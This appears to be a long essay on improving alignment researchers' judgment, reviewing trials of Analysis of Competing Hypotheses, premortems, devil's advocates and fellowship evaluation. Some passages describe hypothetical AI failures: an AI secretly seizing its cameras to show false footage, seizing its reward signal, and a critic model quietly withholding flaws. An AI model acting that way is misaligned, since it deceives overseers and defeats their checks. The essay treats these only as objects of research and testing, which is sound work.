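A month of scored predictions can show a researcher that her judgment is inaccurate without showing which of her beliefs is wrong. To find the wrong belief, she or someone else has to criticise the model behind the predictions. Intelligence agencies have spent about twenty years training analysts to do this by written procedure. The best-known procedure has done badly in trials, and some simpler practices have done better. None of the trials described here used alignment researchers, so whether a practice transfers also depends on how closely alignment research resembles the setting where it worked.

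### Why agencies adopted Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

*Structured analytic techniques* are written procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and less biased. The most famous is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer devised at the CIA. These techniques were optional until two failures changed the agencies' minds: the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which helped to justify the 2003 invasion. A 2004 US law required agencies to use the techniques, and Britain made similar reforms. A 2009 US government handbook described ACH as highly effective but cited no evidence.

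ACH targets a particular form of confirmation bias. An analyst picks a likely explanation, finds plenty of evidence that fits it, and doesn't notice that most of this evidence fits the other explanations too. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
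2. List the evidence for and against each one, including things you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
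6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Heuer calls the ranking in step 5 rough and tells analysts to make the decision themselves instead of reading it off the table. In later, more mechanical versions, analysts score each cell from −2 to +2 and add up only the negative scores for each hypothesis, so evidence in its favour doesn't count.

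### The trial with British analysts

In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published the most informative trial. They randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average, into two groups. One group took its scheduled ACH course and then used ACH on a test problem. Analysts in the other group used any approach they liked on the problem and took the course afterwards.

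The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts learned twelve facts about the man, such as whether he was under 40 and used social media, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the facts are independent of each other, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The analysts gave their own probability for each tribe and rated how useful each fact was.

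| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between a fact's rated and real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Correlation between the quality of those ratings and error | −0.10 | −0.42 |

ACH did not make the analysts more accurate. Their error was slightly larger with it, but that difference could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in the next two rows. Analysts using ACH were much better at telling which facts were useful, which is what step 3 is for. In the group without ACH, analysts who rated the facts better made smaller errors, but in the ACH group they were no more accurate than those who rated the facts badly. Mandel and his colleagues suspect that analysts lose what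 they learn in step 3 when they add up the scores in step 5. They hadn't predicted this result and want it replicated.

Both groups did poorly. Random numbers would have given an average error of 0.33, but ignoring all twelve facts and answering 25% for every tribe would have given about 0.14, and copying out the tribes' population shares about 0.10. When nearly everyone does this badly, a trial may not detect a modest benefit. The problem also came with its hypotheses already listed, so the trial couldn't test whether ACH makes people think of more of them. Mandel and his colleagues respond to the criticism that the problem was artificial by arguing that a method which fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is reasonable for ACH's scoring step, but less so for steps that a tidy problem makes unnecessary.

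*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined what the same 50 analysts wrote while they worked. Of the 25 in the ACH group, only 5 followed the rule of counting inconsistencies alone, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. Only 3 used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 without ACH. About a third of each group picked the right tribe.

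The trial tested what trained analysts do when told to use ACH, which is what an agency would get in practice. A defender of ACH could still object that it never tested the real method, because the analysts departed from the rule. But they had a good reason to, since the rule discards half the evidence.

### Other tests of ACH

One earlier study found a benefit only for beginners. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues gave 24 people 60 pieces of evidence about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa (*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, 2004; published in a journal in 2008). There were three possible causes, and nobody has settled which was right. After every 15 pieces, people divided 100 points among the three causes to show how confident they were in each.

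The researchers then checked whether people who favoured a cause also rated the next batch of evidence as more supportive of it. Among those with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People gave more weight to evidence that supported their favoured cause, but rarely mistook evidence against it for support. The result for beginners is encouraging for anyone who trains newcomers, but it compares seven people with five, and the groups also rated the evidence at different times.

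Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried to make the evidence more like real intelligence by using words such as "likely" and informants who varied in reliability. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The cases had no correct answer, so they tested whether each person's judgments were consistent with each other and with that person's own reading of the evidence. ACH didn't help on any of the tests. When the same case came up with the two sides swapped, people's probabilities shifted by 0.22 on average with ACH and 0.18 without it.

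People who used ACH also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. When they thought an informant was no better than a coin toss, they still moved their ratings towards his claims, about 30% as far as they would have for a perfectly reliable informant. The study didn't measure this in the other group. A researcher who believes that a model's statements about itself mean nothing could make the same mistake by entering them in the table.

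Even the layout of the table may be wrong. In later work, Dhami and other colleagues gave 161 students and staff at a British university a problem in which counting only supporting evidence would lead to hypothesis A, and giving weight to contrary evidence would lead to B. Most people chose A when they saw the evidence in ACH's layout or as plain text, but most chose B when the table listed the hypotheses down the side instead, with all the evidence about each one in a single row.

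The same team then tested 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets who had not learned ACH. Two-thirds already weighed the evidence on both sides, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, so most analysts may not make the mistake that ACH is meant to correct. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer, but only 3 of the 9 who relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH requires, did.

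John Wilcox and Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found six experiments on ACH and concluded that the technique as a whole brings little or no benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help. Mandel helped to run several of those experiments, so the review isn't independent of them. But the studies it covers by other researchers don't show a reliable benefit either.

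### Why counting inconsistencies fails

Suppose a team is comparing two explanations for the odd behaviour of the model trained on insecure code. Explanation A is that the training changed the model's behaviour in general. Explanation B is that it changed only how the model writes code, and everything else is noise. The team has five independent findings. Four are odd outputs, such as the low self-rating, and each had a 90% chance of appearing if A is true and 30% if B is true. The fifth is the model's refusal to give a napalm recipe, which had a 20% chance under A and 80% under B. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

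Each odd output favours A by three to one, and the refusal favours B by four to one. If the explanations started out equally likely, the odds in favour of A are now

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^4 \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac{81}{4} \approx 20 \text{ to } 1$$

Now suppose the team uses ACH. The odd outputs are consistent with A and arguably with B, because things with a 30% chance often happen. The refusal is inconsistent with A. So A has one inconsistency, B has none, and the team chooses B.

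A stricter team that marks a 30% chance as "inconsistent" would count four inconsistencies for B and choose A. ACH doesn't define "consistent", so two teams that agree completely about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions.

The table also has no place for how likely each explanation was at the start. If experience suggests that B was 20 times as likely as A, the five findings only make the two about equally likely. The calculation also assumes the findings are independent. If one badly chosen setting produced all four odd outputs, they count as a single finding, and the odds become 3 to 4, slightly in B's favour. People who use ACH tend to overlook this kind of dependence. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence.

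Heuer mentions a refinement that solves part of the problem. The team writes in each cell how probable the finding would be if the hypothesis were true, then multiplies the ratios between these probabilities instead of keeping a tally. Rough ratios such as "three times as likely" are enough to show which findings matter. Some evidence suggests that analysts can learn this kind of reasoning. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, analysts worked through eight problems, and the share who always chose the hypothesis they had called more probable rose from 53% to 83% after brief training in Bayesian reasoning.

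### Considering the opposite

A much simpler practice targets the same bias. Before accepting or dismissing a result, the researcher asks how she would have judged the same experiment if it had come out the other way. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984 on people with strong views about the death penalty, who read studies for and against its deterrent effect. Imagining the opposite result made people less inclined to find fault only with the studies they disliked, while being told to be fair and unbiased made little difference.

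Asking whether the same evidence would have been enough for an unwelcome result takes no special setting, and alignment researchers have many chances to do it. Suppose the deception probe flags few honest replies, as the researcher hoped, and she is about to write up the result after one run. She asks whether one run would have satisfied her if the probe had failed. If she would have checked the labels and run it again, she should do that now.

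People can also practise resisting confirmation bias. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that one session of a video game that showed players their own biases and gave them feedback reduced several biases for at least two months. In a 2019 follow-up, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether such training works outside the laboratory. Business students worked on a case that resembled the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, some before and some after the training, without knowing that the two were connected. Those trained first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their first hypothesis.

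That is the best evidence in this area that practice in criticising one's own thinking transfers to a different problem. But it concerns one decision in a classroom, and the case contained the data needed to see the mistake, whereas a researcher often has to think of the experiment that would produce such data.

### Premortems

Gary Klein's *premortem* is meant to reduce overconfidence in a plan and people's reluctance to criticise a plan their colleagues like. Before a project starts, the leader asks the team to imagine that a year has passed and the project has failed. Each person works alone to write down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading their reasons out, and the team changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. People can criticise the plan without being disloyal because the exercise assumes that it failed.

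In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people give longer and more specific explanations of an event when they treat it as certain than when they treat it as only possible. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins later had students assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it. Neither study shows that premortems make projects succeed more often, and lowering people's confidence is useful only if they were too confident in the plan.

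In alignment research, a premortem should work best for familiar kinds of experimental failure. A team planning the deception probe would probably think of labels that reveal the topic, or of a model too small to deceive anyone. It is less likely to think of a failure that no one has seen yet. The team should also put a probability on each possible cause of failure and check it later, to learn whether its premortems predict failures.

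### Dissenters, devil's advocates and outsiders

A *devil's advocate* is someone whose job is to argue against the group's view, whatever they think of it. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions after devil's advocacy than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But in experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more original ideas than groups with an assigned one. People who know that an objection is part of a role can answer it without taking it seriously.

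Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after the failure of 1973, but the unit didn't prevent the failure of October 2023. One case can't show that the unit was useless, because successful warnings attract less attention.

A research team that wants real dissent has to include people who disagree. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Gregorio Convertino and others in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Nine groups is a very small sample, but alignment researchers can form a team with differing views more easily than most people, since experienced ones so often disagree about which proposals are good.

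A team can get disagreement with little effort by asking an outside reviewer. The team gives her the question and the data, and she writes down her own explanation before she sees the team's conclusion. No trial has tested this with alignment projects, but the experiments with blurred pictures suggest that hearing the team's answer first would make it harder for her to come up with her own.

Outside reviewers know less about the work, so many of their objections will be ones the team has already checked, and a team that hears too many of these stops listening. It helps if the reviewer picks the one objection she thinks is most likely to be right and names a test for it.

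### Keeping a record of surprises

Charles Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he made a note at once of any fact that went against his conclusions, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. Heuer's advice to keep a record of surprises addresses the same problem, and also the habit of explaining surprises away one at a time.

Nobody seems to have tested such records in a controlled trial. Every researcher meets surprises, so a list of six proves nothing by itself. A researcher who also writes down her predictions, with a probability for each, can work out how many surprises to expect. Suppose she makes 40 independent predictions and gives each a 95% chance of being right. If her probabilities are accurate, about two should fail. The chance of six or more failing is about 1.4%, so six surprises would be good evidence that something in her model is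 wrong.

She can then look for a cause that several of them share. If four of the six happened when the model might have noticed it was being tested, she has a new hypothesis. She should check it on new cases, since she found it in the old ones.

### Averaging independent judgments

Different people make different errors, and averaging cancels some of them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tried this on their 50 analysts' answers, after correcting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 1. For example, if someone gave the tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the correction subtracted 5 points from each. The correction alone cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging all 50 corrected answers cut it to 0.09, 61% below the original, and averaging just three people's answers gave most of the gain from averaging.

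These figures make averaging look better than it was. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because it pulls every answer towards 25%, and none of the right answers was very far from that. Anyone could have got an error of about 0.09 by copying the population shares. However, averaging the analysts' answers also brought the ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, and averaging random numbers didn't. So the analysts knew something that was hard to see in their individual answers.

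How much a research team gains depends on how similar its members' errors are. If each person's typical error is $\sigma$ and any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of an average of $n$ people is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging four people's estimates halves the typical error if their errors are unrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all learned from the same mentor, averaging reduces the typical error by only 21%, and by no more than 29% however many such people are added.

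Team members should therefore write down their probabilities before they discuss them. This is easy for a question such as whether the deception probe will work on a larger model. It is harder when people disagree about what matters, because two research agendas can't be averaged into one. Averaging probabilities improves the team's estimate, but it doesn't improve each member's judgment unless they go on to find out why their numbers differed.

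### Proposing a solution and looking for the story in which it fails

Alignment researchers have also developed a method of their own. Paul Christiano, a theorist who founded the Alignment Research Center, describes it in *My research methodology*. He wants a training method that never produces an AI system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces such a system. If he can, even if the story is unlikely, he rejects the method and looks for one that avoids the problem.

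He gives three examples, each starting where the last one failed. In the first, an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan it expects them to like best. In the story of how this fails, the AI understands the world better than its judges do and finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows people appealing but false footage.

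So he gives the judges AI assistants that point out consequences they would miss. In the next story, the AI has learned a picture of the world from a huge amount of video, and this picture is too complex for anyone to break into pieces that assistants could check. It includes events that no camera records, such as what a hidden computer is doing, and the judges still can't find out about them.

His third proposal is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. He then imagines an AI that simulates everything atom by atom and reads the video off the simulation, so that nothing in the simulation corresponds to the things people care about. When he filled in the details, he found that this couldn't work, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. But a more modest version, in which the AI uses concepts that are simpler than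 ours or just alien, still seemed possible to him.

Christiano criticises the objection as hard as the proposal, which keeps the method from being mere pessimism. He does this by adding concrete detail. A learner can do the same with the deception probe. "The model might hide its deception from the probe" is too vague to assess, so she should say what the model would have to learn, what in its training would reward that, and what the probe would then read.

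In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski, another alignment theorist, extends the method, describing it as a game between a Builder, who argues that a plan is safe, and a Breaker, who looks for counterexamples. The two are partners, each responsible for catching a different kind of mistake. The Builder only has to claim that the plan will probably work, but if she thinks a counterexample is unlikely, she has to state the assumption that makes it unlikely. The Breaker can then attack that assumption.

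Demski adds that one unlikely counterexample may be a sign of many others. If a plan can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 3% chance, there is a 26% chance that at least one happens. He also warns outsiders against reading a Breaker's stories as forecasts. When a researcher asks what happens if an AI seizes control of its own reward signal, she may only mean that nothing in the plan rules it out.

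A commenter on Demski's post objects that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose someone proposes to train an AI by rewarding it for approaching diamonds. The Breaker says the AI might learn to care about the reward process instead, so the Builder replaces ordinary reward training with something complicated. The commenter would rather ask which training conditions lead an AI to care about diamonds and which lead it to care about the reward process. Researchers can start to answer that with experiments on current models.

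Demski replies that the Builder is free to make that argument, and wonders whether the problem is how he plays the game. The commenter still has a point about how people use the method, because a vivid story of failure can feel like a refutation. A simple safeguard is to ask after each counterexample whether a feasible experiment could show how likely it is, and to run that experiment before giving up the plan.

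Christiano also wants theoretical and empirical research to go on at the same time. He sees theory as a fast first step, and gives about even odds that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work will matter. No one has compared researchers who use his method with researchers who don't. The method produces objections that others can inspect, but when an objection is about a system that doesn't exist yet, the only test is whether other people still find it plausible.

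### AI models as critics

AI models can supply objections in seconds, and on some tasks those objections are good. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in computer code. It caught more of the planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that weren't there. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Current models are far more capable. The experiment worked because somebody could check each reported bug. People can also check objections to much of alignment research, such as those about training code, statistics and missing comparisons.

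Checking whether a research plan addresses the right problem takes longer than checking a bug, so a researcher may be tempted to accept the model's answer without checking it.

A model could also withhold criticism, and that would be hard to detect. If it reports no serious flaws in a plan, the plan may be sound, or the model may have missed the flaws or left them out.

A researcher can still use an objection from a model she doesn't trust, because she can check it herself. But she shouldn't treat a model's failure to find flaws as evidence that a project is sound until she has tested the model. She can do this by planting known flaws in old projects and counting how many it finds. She can frame half the projects as safety research and half as capabilities research, in case the model treats them differently. Ten planted flaws would be enough to show that a model is useless as a critic. Detecting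 a small difference between the two halves is a job for a laboratory rather than a mentor, because distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 50% one would take roughly 400 flaws in each half.

Asking models from several developers may help, but models trained on similar data probably share some blind spots, and the formula for averaging applies to them too.

### Which practices to use

In the table, "supported" means that controlled studies of other tasks found a benefit and that alignment researchers can usually reproduce the conditions. "Plausible" means that the reasoning is good but the evidence is indirect. Most of these practices improve the decision at hand. Only the training against confirmation bias has been followed by better unaided choices on a different problem.

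| Practice | Verdict | Main reason | When to use it in alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite result | Supported | Reduced one-sided criticism of evidence, and related training carried over to a business case | Before accepting or dismissing any result |
| Averaging independent probabilities | Supported | Improved analysts' ranking of hypotheses | For questions with a clear outcome, if people write their answers before talking |
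| Estimating how likely each finding is under each hypothesis | Plausible | Follows from probability theory, and brief training made analysts more consistent | When the team can tell which findings are independent |
| Premortem | Plausible | Lowers confidence, with no evidence yet of better results | For projects that can fail in familiar ways |
| Sincere dissenters and outside reviewers | Plausible | Dissent produced more original ideas in small experiments | When the reviewer can see the data before the conclusion |
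| Record of surprises | Plausible | No trials, but cheap | Together with scored predictions |
| Proposal and counterexample | Plausible | Produces specific objections, with no comparison group | For future systems, with an experiment wherever one is affordable |
| AI model that raises objections | Plausible | Finds errors that people can check | For code, statistics and missing comparisons |
| Assigned devil's advocate | Unsupported as a substitute for real dissent | Better than no criticism, but worse than a sincere dissenter | Only if nobody on the team disagrees |
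| Counting inconsistencies, as in ACH | Unsupported | No gain in accuracy, and the tally can reverse the right answer | Not recommended |
| AI model's approval of a safety plan | Unsupported | A model may miss flaws or hold them back | Not until someone has tested that model on planted flaws |

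## Testing whether judgment has improved

A programme lead who adopts some of these practices still has to find out whether they work. Alignment fellowships have trained hundreds of people, but their published results can't show whether the practices work.

### What fellowships and mentors seem to achieve

According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS has had 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have joined its four-month Fellows Program since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows later worked full-time at Anthropic.

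Both programmes choose people who already look likely to succeed. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants, and many of those it picked might have published papers and found jobs anyway. Jobs and papers also depend on more than judgment. Alumni credit MATS with useful contacts, a stronger CV and references from mentors as well as better skills, and a good reference can get someone hired without improving her choice of experiments. These answers come from 123 alumni who chose to respond to a survey, so MATS treats the results as an upper bound.

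Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* None had published a comparison group or fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. She cites a survey in which 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway. They might also have been willing to work unpaid because they expected to learn a lot.

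She proposes comparing people who barely got in with people who barely missed, since luck probably decided between them. Some evidence supports this assumption about luck. A senior researcher who re-rated 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale typically changed their ratings by more than a point, and the two who turned out strongest had initial ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average". In an analysis by MATS (2026), application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort.

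Someone who helps run another programme objected that most of its value comes from its best few participants, whom this comparison leaves out. When a different commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A programme could pay applicants it narrowly rejected to take the same test of judgment as its fellows, but a difference in scores could still come from the mentor, money or computing power the fellows received.

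Research on scientific mentorship covers far more people but has a similar problem. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) traced nearly 40,000 scientists. Those whose mentors later won a prize were two to four times as likely as similar scientists with other mentors to have what Chemistry World calls a "superstar career", judged by prizes, citations and election to the US National Academy of Sciences. Students can't have chosen these mentors for the prize, since it came later. But a student who can spot a rising scientist may already have good research taste, and a rising scientist can pick better students.

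The most successful protégés studied their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. Perhaps the mentors taught them judgment instead of giving them topics, or perhaps the best students were more independent.

### Designing a trial

A non-exhaustive search of papers and web pages found no controlled trial that trained the judgment of alignment or machine-learning researchers and then tested it.

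Researchers have run randomised trials on other AI safety questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports one in which 153 novices did laboratory work with help from either language models or the internet. About 5% of the language-model group (four people) and 7% of the internet group (five people) finished the whole workflow. A trial can't detect a modest benefit on a task that almost everyone fails, so a programme lead should first try the test on a few people to check that it isn't too hard.

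In a reply to Thomas-Walters's audit, MATS gave three reasons for not admitting people at random. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and a weaker cohort could be harmful if very powerful AI is only a few years away. A trial of judgment training can instead assign people at random after they have been admitted, so nobody loses a place and mentors still choose their fellows.

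The easiest way to test whether judgment has improved is with a waiting list. All the fellows take a judgment test, and the programme lead randomly picks half of them to start the four-week training. The others start after the final test. Until then, they spend the same number of hours on another activity, because extra time thinking about research might help by itself.

If the waiting group discusses papers, the trial tests the whole training package. Testing whether writing down a mental model helps requires a waiting group that makes the same predictions and gets the same feedback as the trained group, but doesn't write down any models. The difference between the groups will probably be smaller then, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

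Trainees need to be tested on pairs of methods they haven't seen, with known results, and the procedure Wen and colleagues used to build such pairs is worth copying. They took both methods from the same paper so that the conditions were comparable, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. They also paid students to check the pairs against the papers. The first round of checks found errors in 11% of the sample, and the fourth found errors in 2.5%. The most common error was misreading which result counted as a win, since a high attack success rate is a success in a paper about attacks but a failure in one about defences.

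Published papers contain few hopeless ideas, but the experiments in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) should include more. AI agents proposed 415 small experiments based on seven papers about language processing, and a separate program attempted all of them, including those the agents had ranked last. AI models judged the results, so a person should recheck a sample. Kanke could not show that the agents' top choices were better than the experiments they had written down first. A trainer should therefore shuffle the options and check that trainees can beat the simple rule of choosing the experiment written first.

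Everyone takes the test again when the training ends and once more three months later, with new pairs each time and no AI help. The waiting group has to stay untrained until the last test, which is the main drawback of this design.

**A transfer test.** The most important test is of decisions in trainees' own projects. Researchers seldom learn how the experiment they rejected would have turned out, but coding agents now make it practical to run both when the experiments are small. Over the three months, each trainee could record five choices between two experiments and have an agent run both. A colleague should propose the second option, because trainees could otherwise make the choice easy by pairing a sensible experiment with a silly one. Reviewers who don't know who was trained would then decide which experiment taught the team more. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant the same coding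 agent so that weak programming couldn't hide good judgment, and hid the final test scores so that nobody could tune their work to them.

Before the trial starts, the programme lead should publish the main measure, the number of participants and the planned analysis. Machine-learning conferences don't require this, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (2025) points out. The analysis should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who skipped half the sessions. Otherwise the training may look effective only because the less committed people dropped out.

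### How many people it takes

Suppose untrained people pick the better of two proposals 60% of the time, and the trainer hopes to raise this to 70%. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.45}{0.01} \approx 350$$

independent judgments. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size.

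This assumes that the answer key is always right. If the key is right only a share $a$ of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the trainees' mistakes, someone whose true accuracy is $p$ matches it at a rate of $ap + (1-a)(1-p)$. With $a = 0.77$, a true accuracy of 60% is measured as 55.4%, and 70% as 60.8%. The measured improvement shrinks from 10 points to about 5, so each group needs about 1,300 judgments.

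The 77% measures how often other safety researchers agreed with the answer key in Baig and colleagues' benchmark, not how often the key was right. If the key and those researchers were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, each would be right about 87% of the time, and 690 judgments per group would be enough. But if they made the same mistakes, the key could be right less than 77% of the time. Adding participants wouldn't help then, because the trial would only measure more precisely how well trainees had learned to agree with the experts.

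Twenty judgments by one person also count for less than twenty by different people. Someone who is impressed by complicated mathematics will make the same mistake on pair after pair. On the research-taste test that MATS gave its applicants, scores on the two halves had a correlation of about 0.64, according to MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses*, so the second half partly repeated what the first had already shown. If each person makes $m$ judgments, and any two by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of

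$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each person makes 20 judgments and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so a group needs about 690 judgments instead of 350, which takes 35 people. The 0.05 is a guess, and it corresponds to true accuracy varying by about 10 points from person to person.

| How often the answer key is right | Visible rise | Independent judgments per group | People per group, at 20 judgments each |
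|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 points | 350 | 35 |
| 87% | 7 points | 690 | about 50 |
| 77% | 5 points | 1,300 | about 80 |

(The number of people grows more slowly than the number of judgments because errors in the key also make one person's scores less alike.)

A MATS cohort of about 120 could supply enough people for the first two rows but not the third. A programme lead with limited time should therefore improve the answer key before recruiting more people. Giving each person more pairs helps only up to a point, because with a correlation of 0.05, even a person who judges a thousand pairs contributes no more than the equivalent of 20 independent judgments.

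Pairs can also share a proposal. Before Baig and colleagues limited how often a proposal could appear, one proposal was in 40 of their 166 pairs, so a trainee who misread it could have got many answers wrong. It is better to draw each person's pairs at random from a large pool.

### False signs of improvement

Mentors' ratings, the obvious alternative to a trial, don't separate judgment from other qualities very well. MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings. Some fellows may be good at all four, but a mentor who likes a fellow may also raise every score.

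Grades for written research plans are also weak predictors of later performance. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that reviewers' grades for fellows' plans had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' later ratings in three successive cohorts, and almost none with publications. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* argues that newcomers also predict their own research success badly, partly because their mood affects how they rate themselves.

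| What seems to have improved | What else could explain it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| She uses the field's vocabulary fluently | She has learned how researchers talk | Ask for a prediction that follows from her explanation and not from a rival one |
| She agrees with her mentor more often | She has learned the mentor's preferences | Test her on known results, including some the mentor predicted wrongly |
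| She is more confident | The material feels familiar | See whether her confidence rose more on right answers than on wrong ones |
| Her mentor rates her higher | The mentor likes her or knows she took the course | Have someone who doesn't know grade single decisions |
| Her research plans are better | Her writing improved, or an AI model helped | Run the first experiment in the plan |
| More of her experiments work | She is choosing safer ones | Ask a colleague to predict the same results, and see whether they were obvious |
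| She scores higher on the test | She remembers the pairs | Use new pairs and supervise the test |

### What five people can learn

A group of five can't detect a 10-point rise with a test like this, but it can learn a lot from its prediction logs. If each person makes 40 predictions a month, the group makes 200. Suppose they gave 60 different experiments about an 80% chance of working, and only 36 (60%) worked. With 60 predictions, chance typically shifts the success rate by about 5 points, so a 20-point gap almost certainly means that the group is overconfident. With only ten such predictions from one person, chance typically shifts the rate by about 13 points, so she can detect only very large mistakes. The group can also sort its errors by type, and may find that it predicts training failures well and the results of honesty tests badly.

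The logs can also show roughly whether the training works, if the five start it a month apart, in random order, and all predict the same experiments throughout. An easy month then helps everyone equally, and trained people can be compared with untrained people on the same questions. The order needs to be random because people tend to sign up for training after a bad month, when their scores would usually recover anyway. Five people can start in 120 different orders, so if the training does nothing, there is only a 1 in 120 chance that the actual order will fit the changes in their scores better than all the others.

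This works only if the benefit is large and the people still waiting don't pick up the methods from their colleagues. Detecting a smaller benefit takes more people, but they don't have to work in the same place. Fourteen groups of five, each assigning its members at random and using the same test, would together have the 70 people needed for a trial with a reliable answer key.
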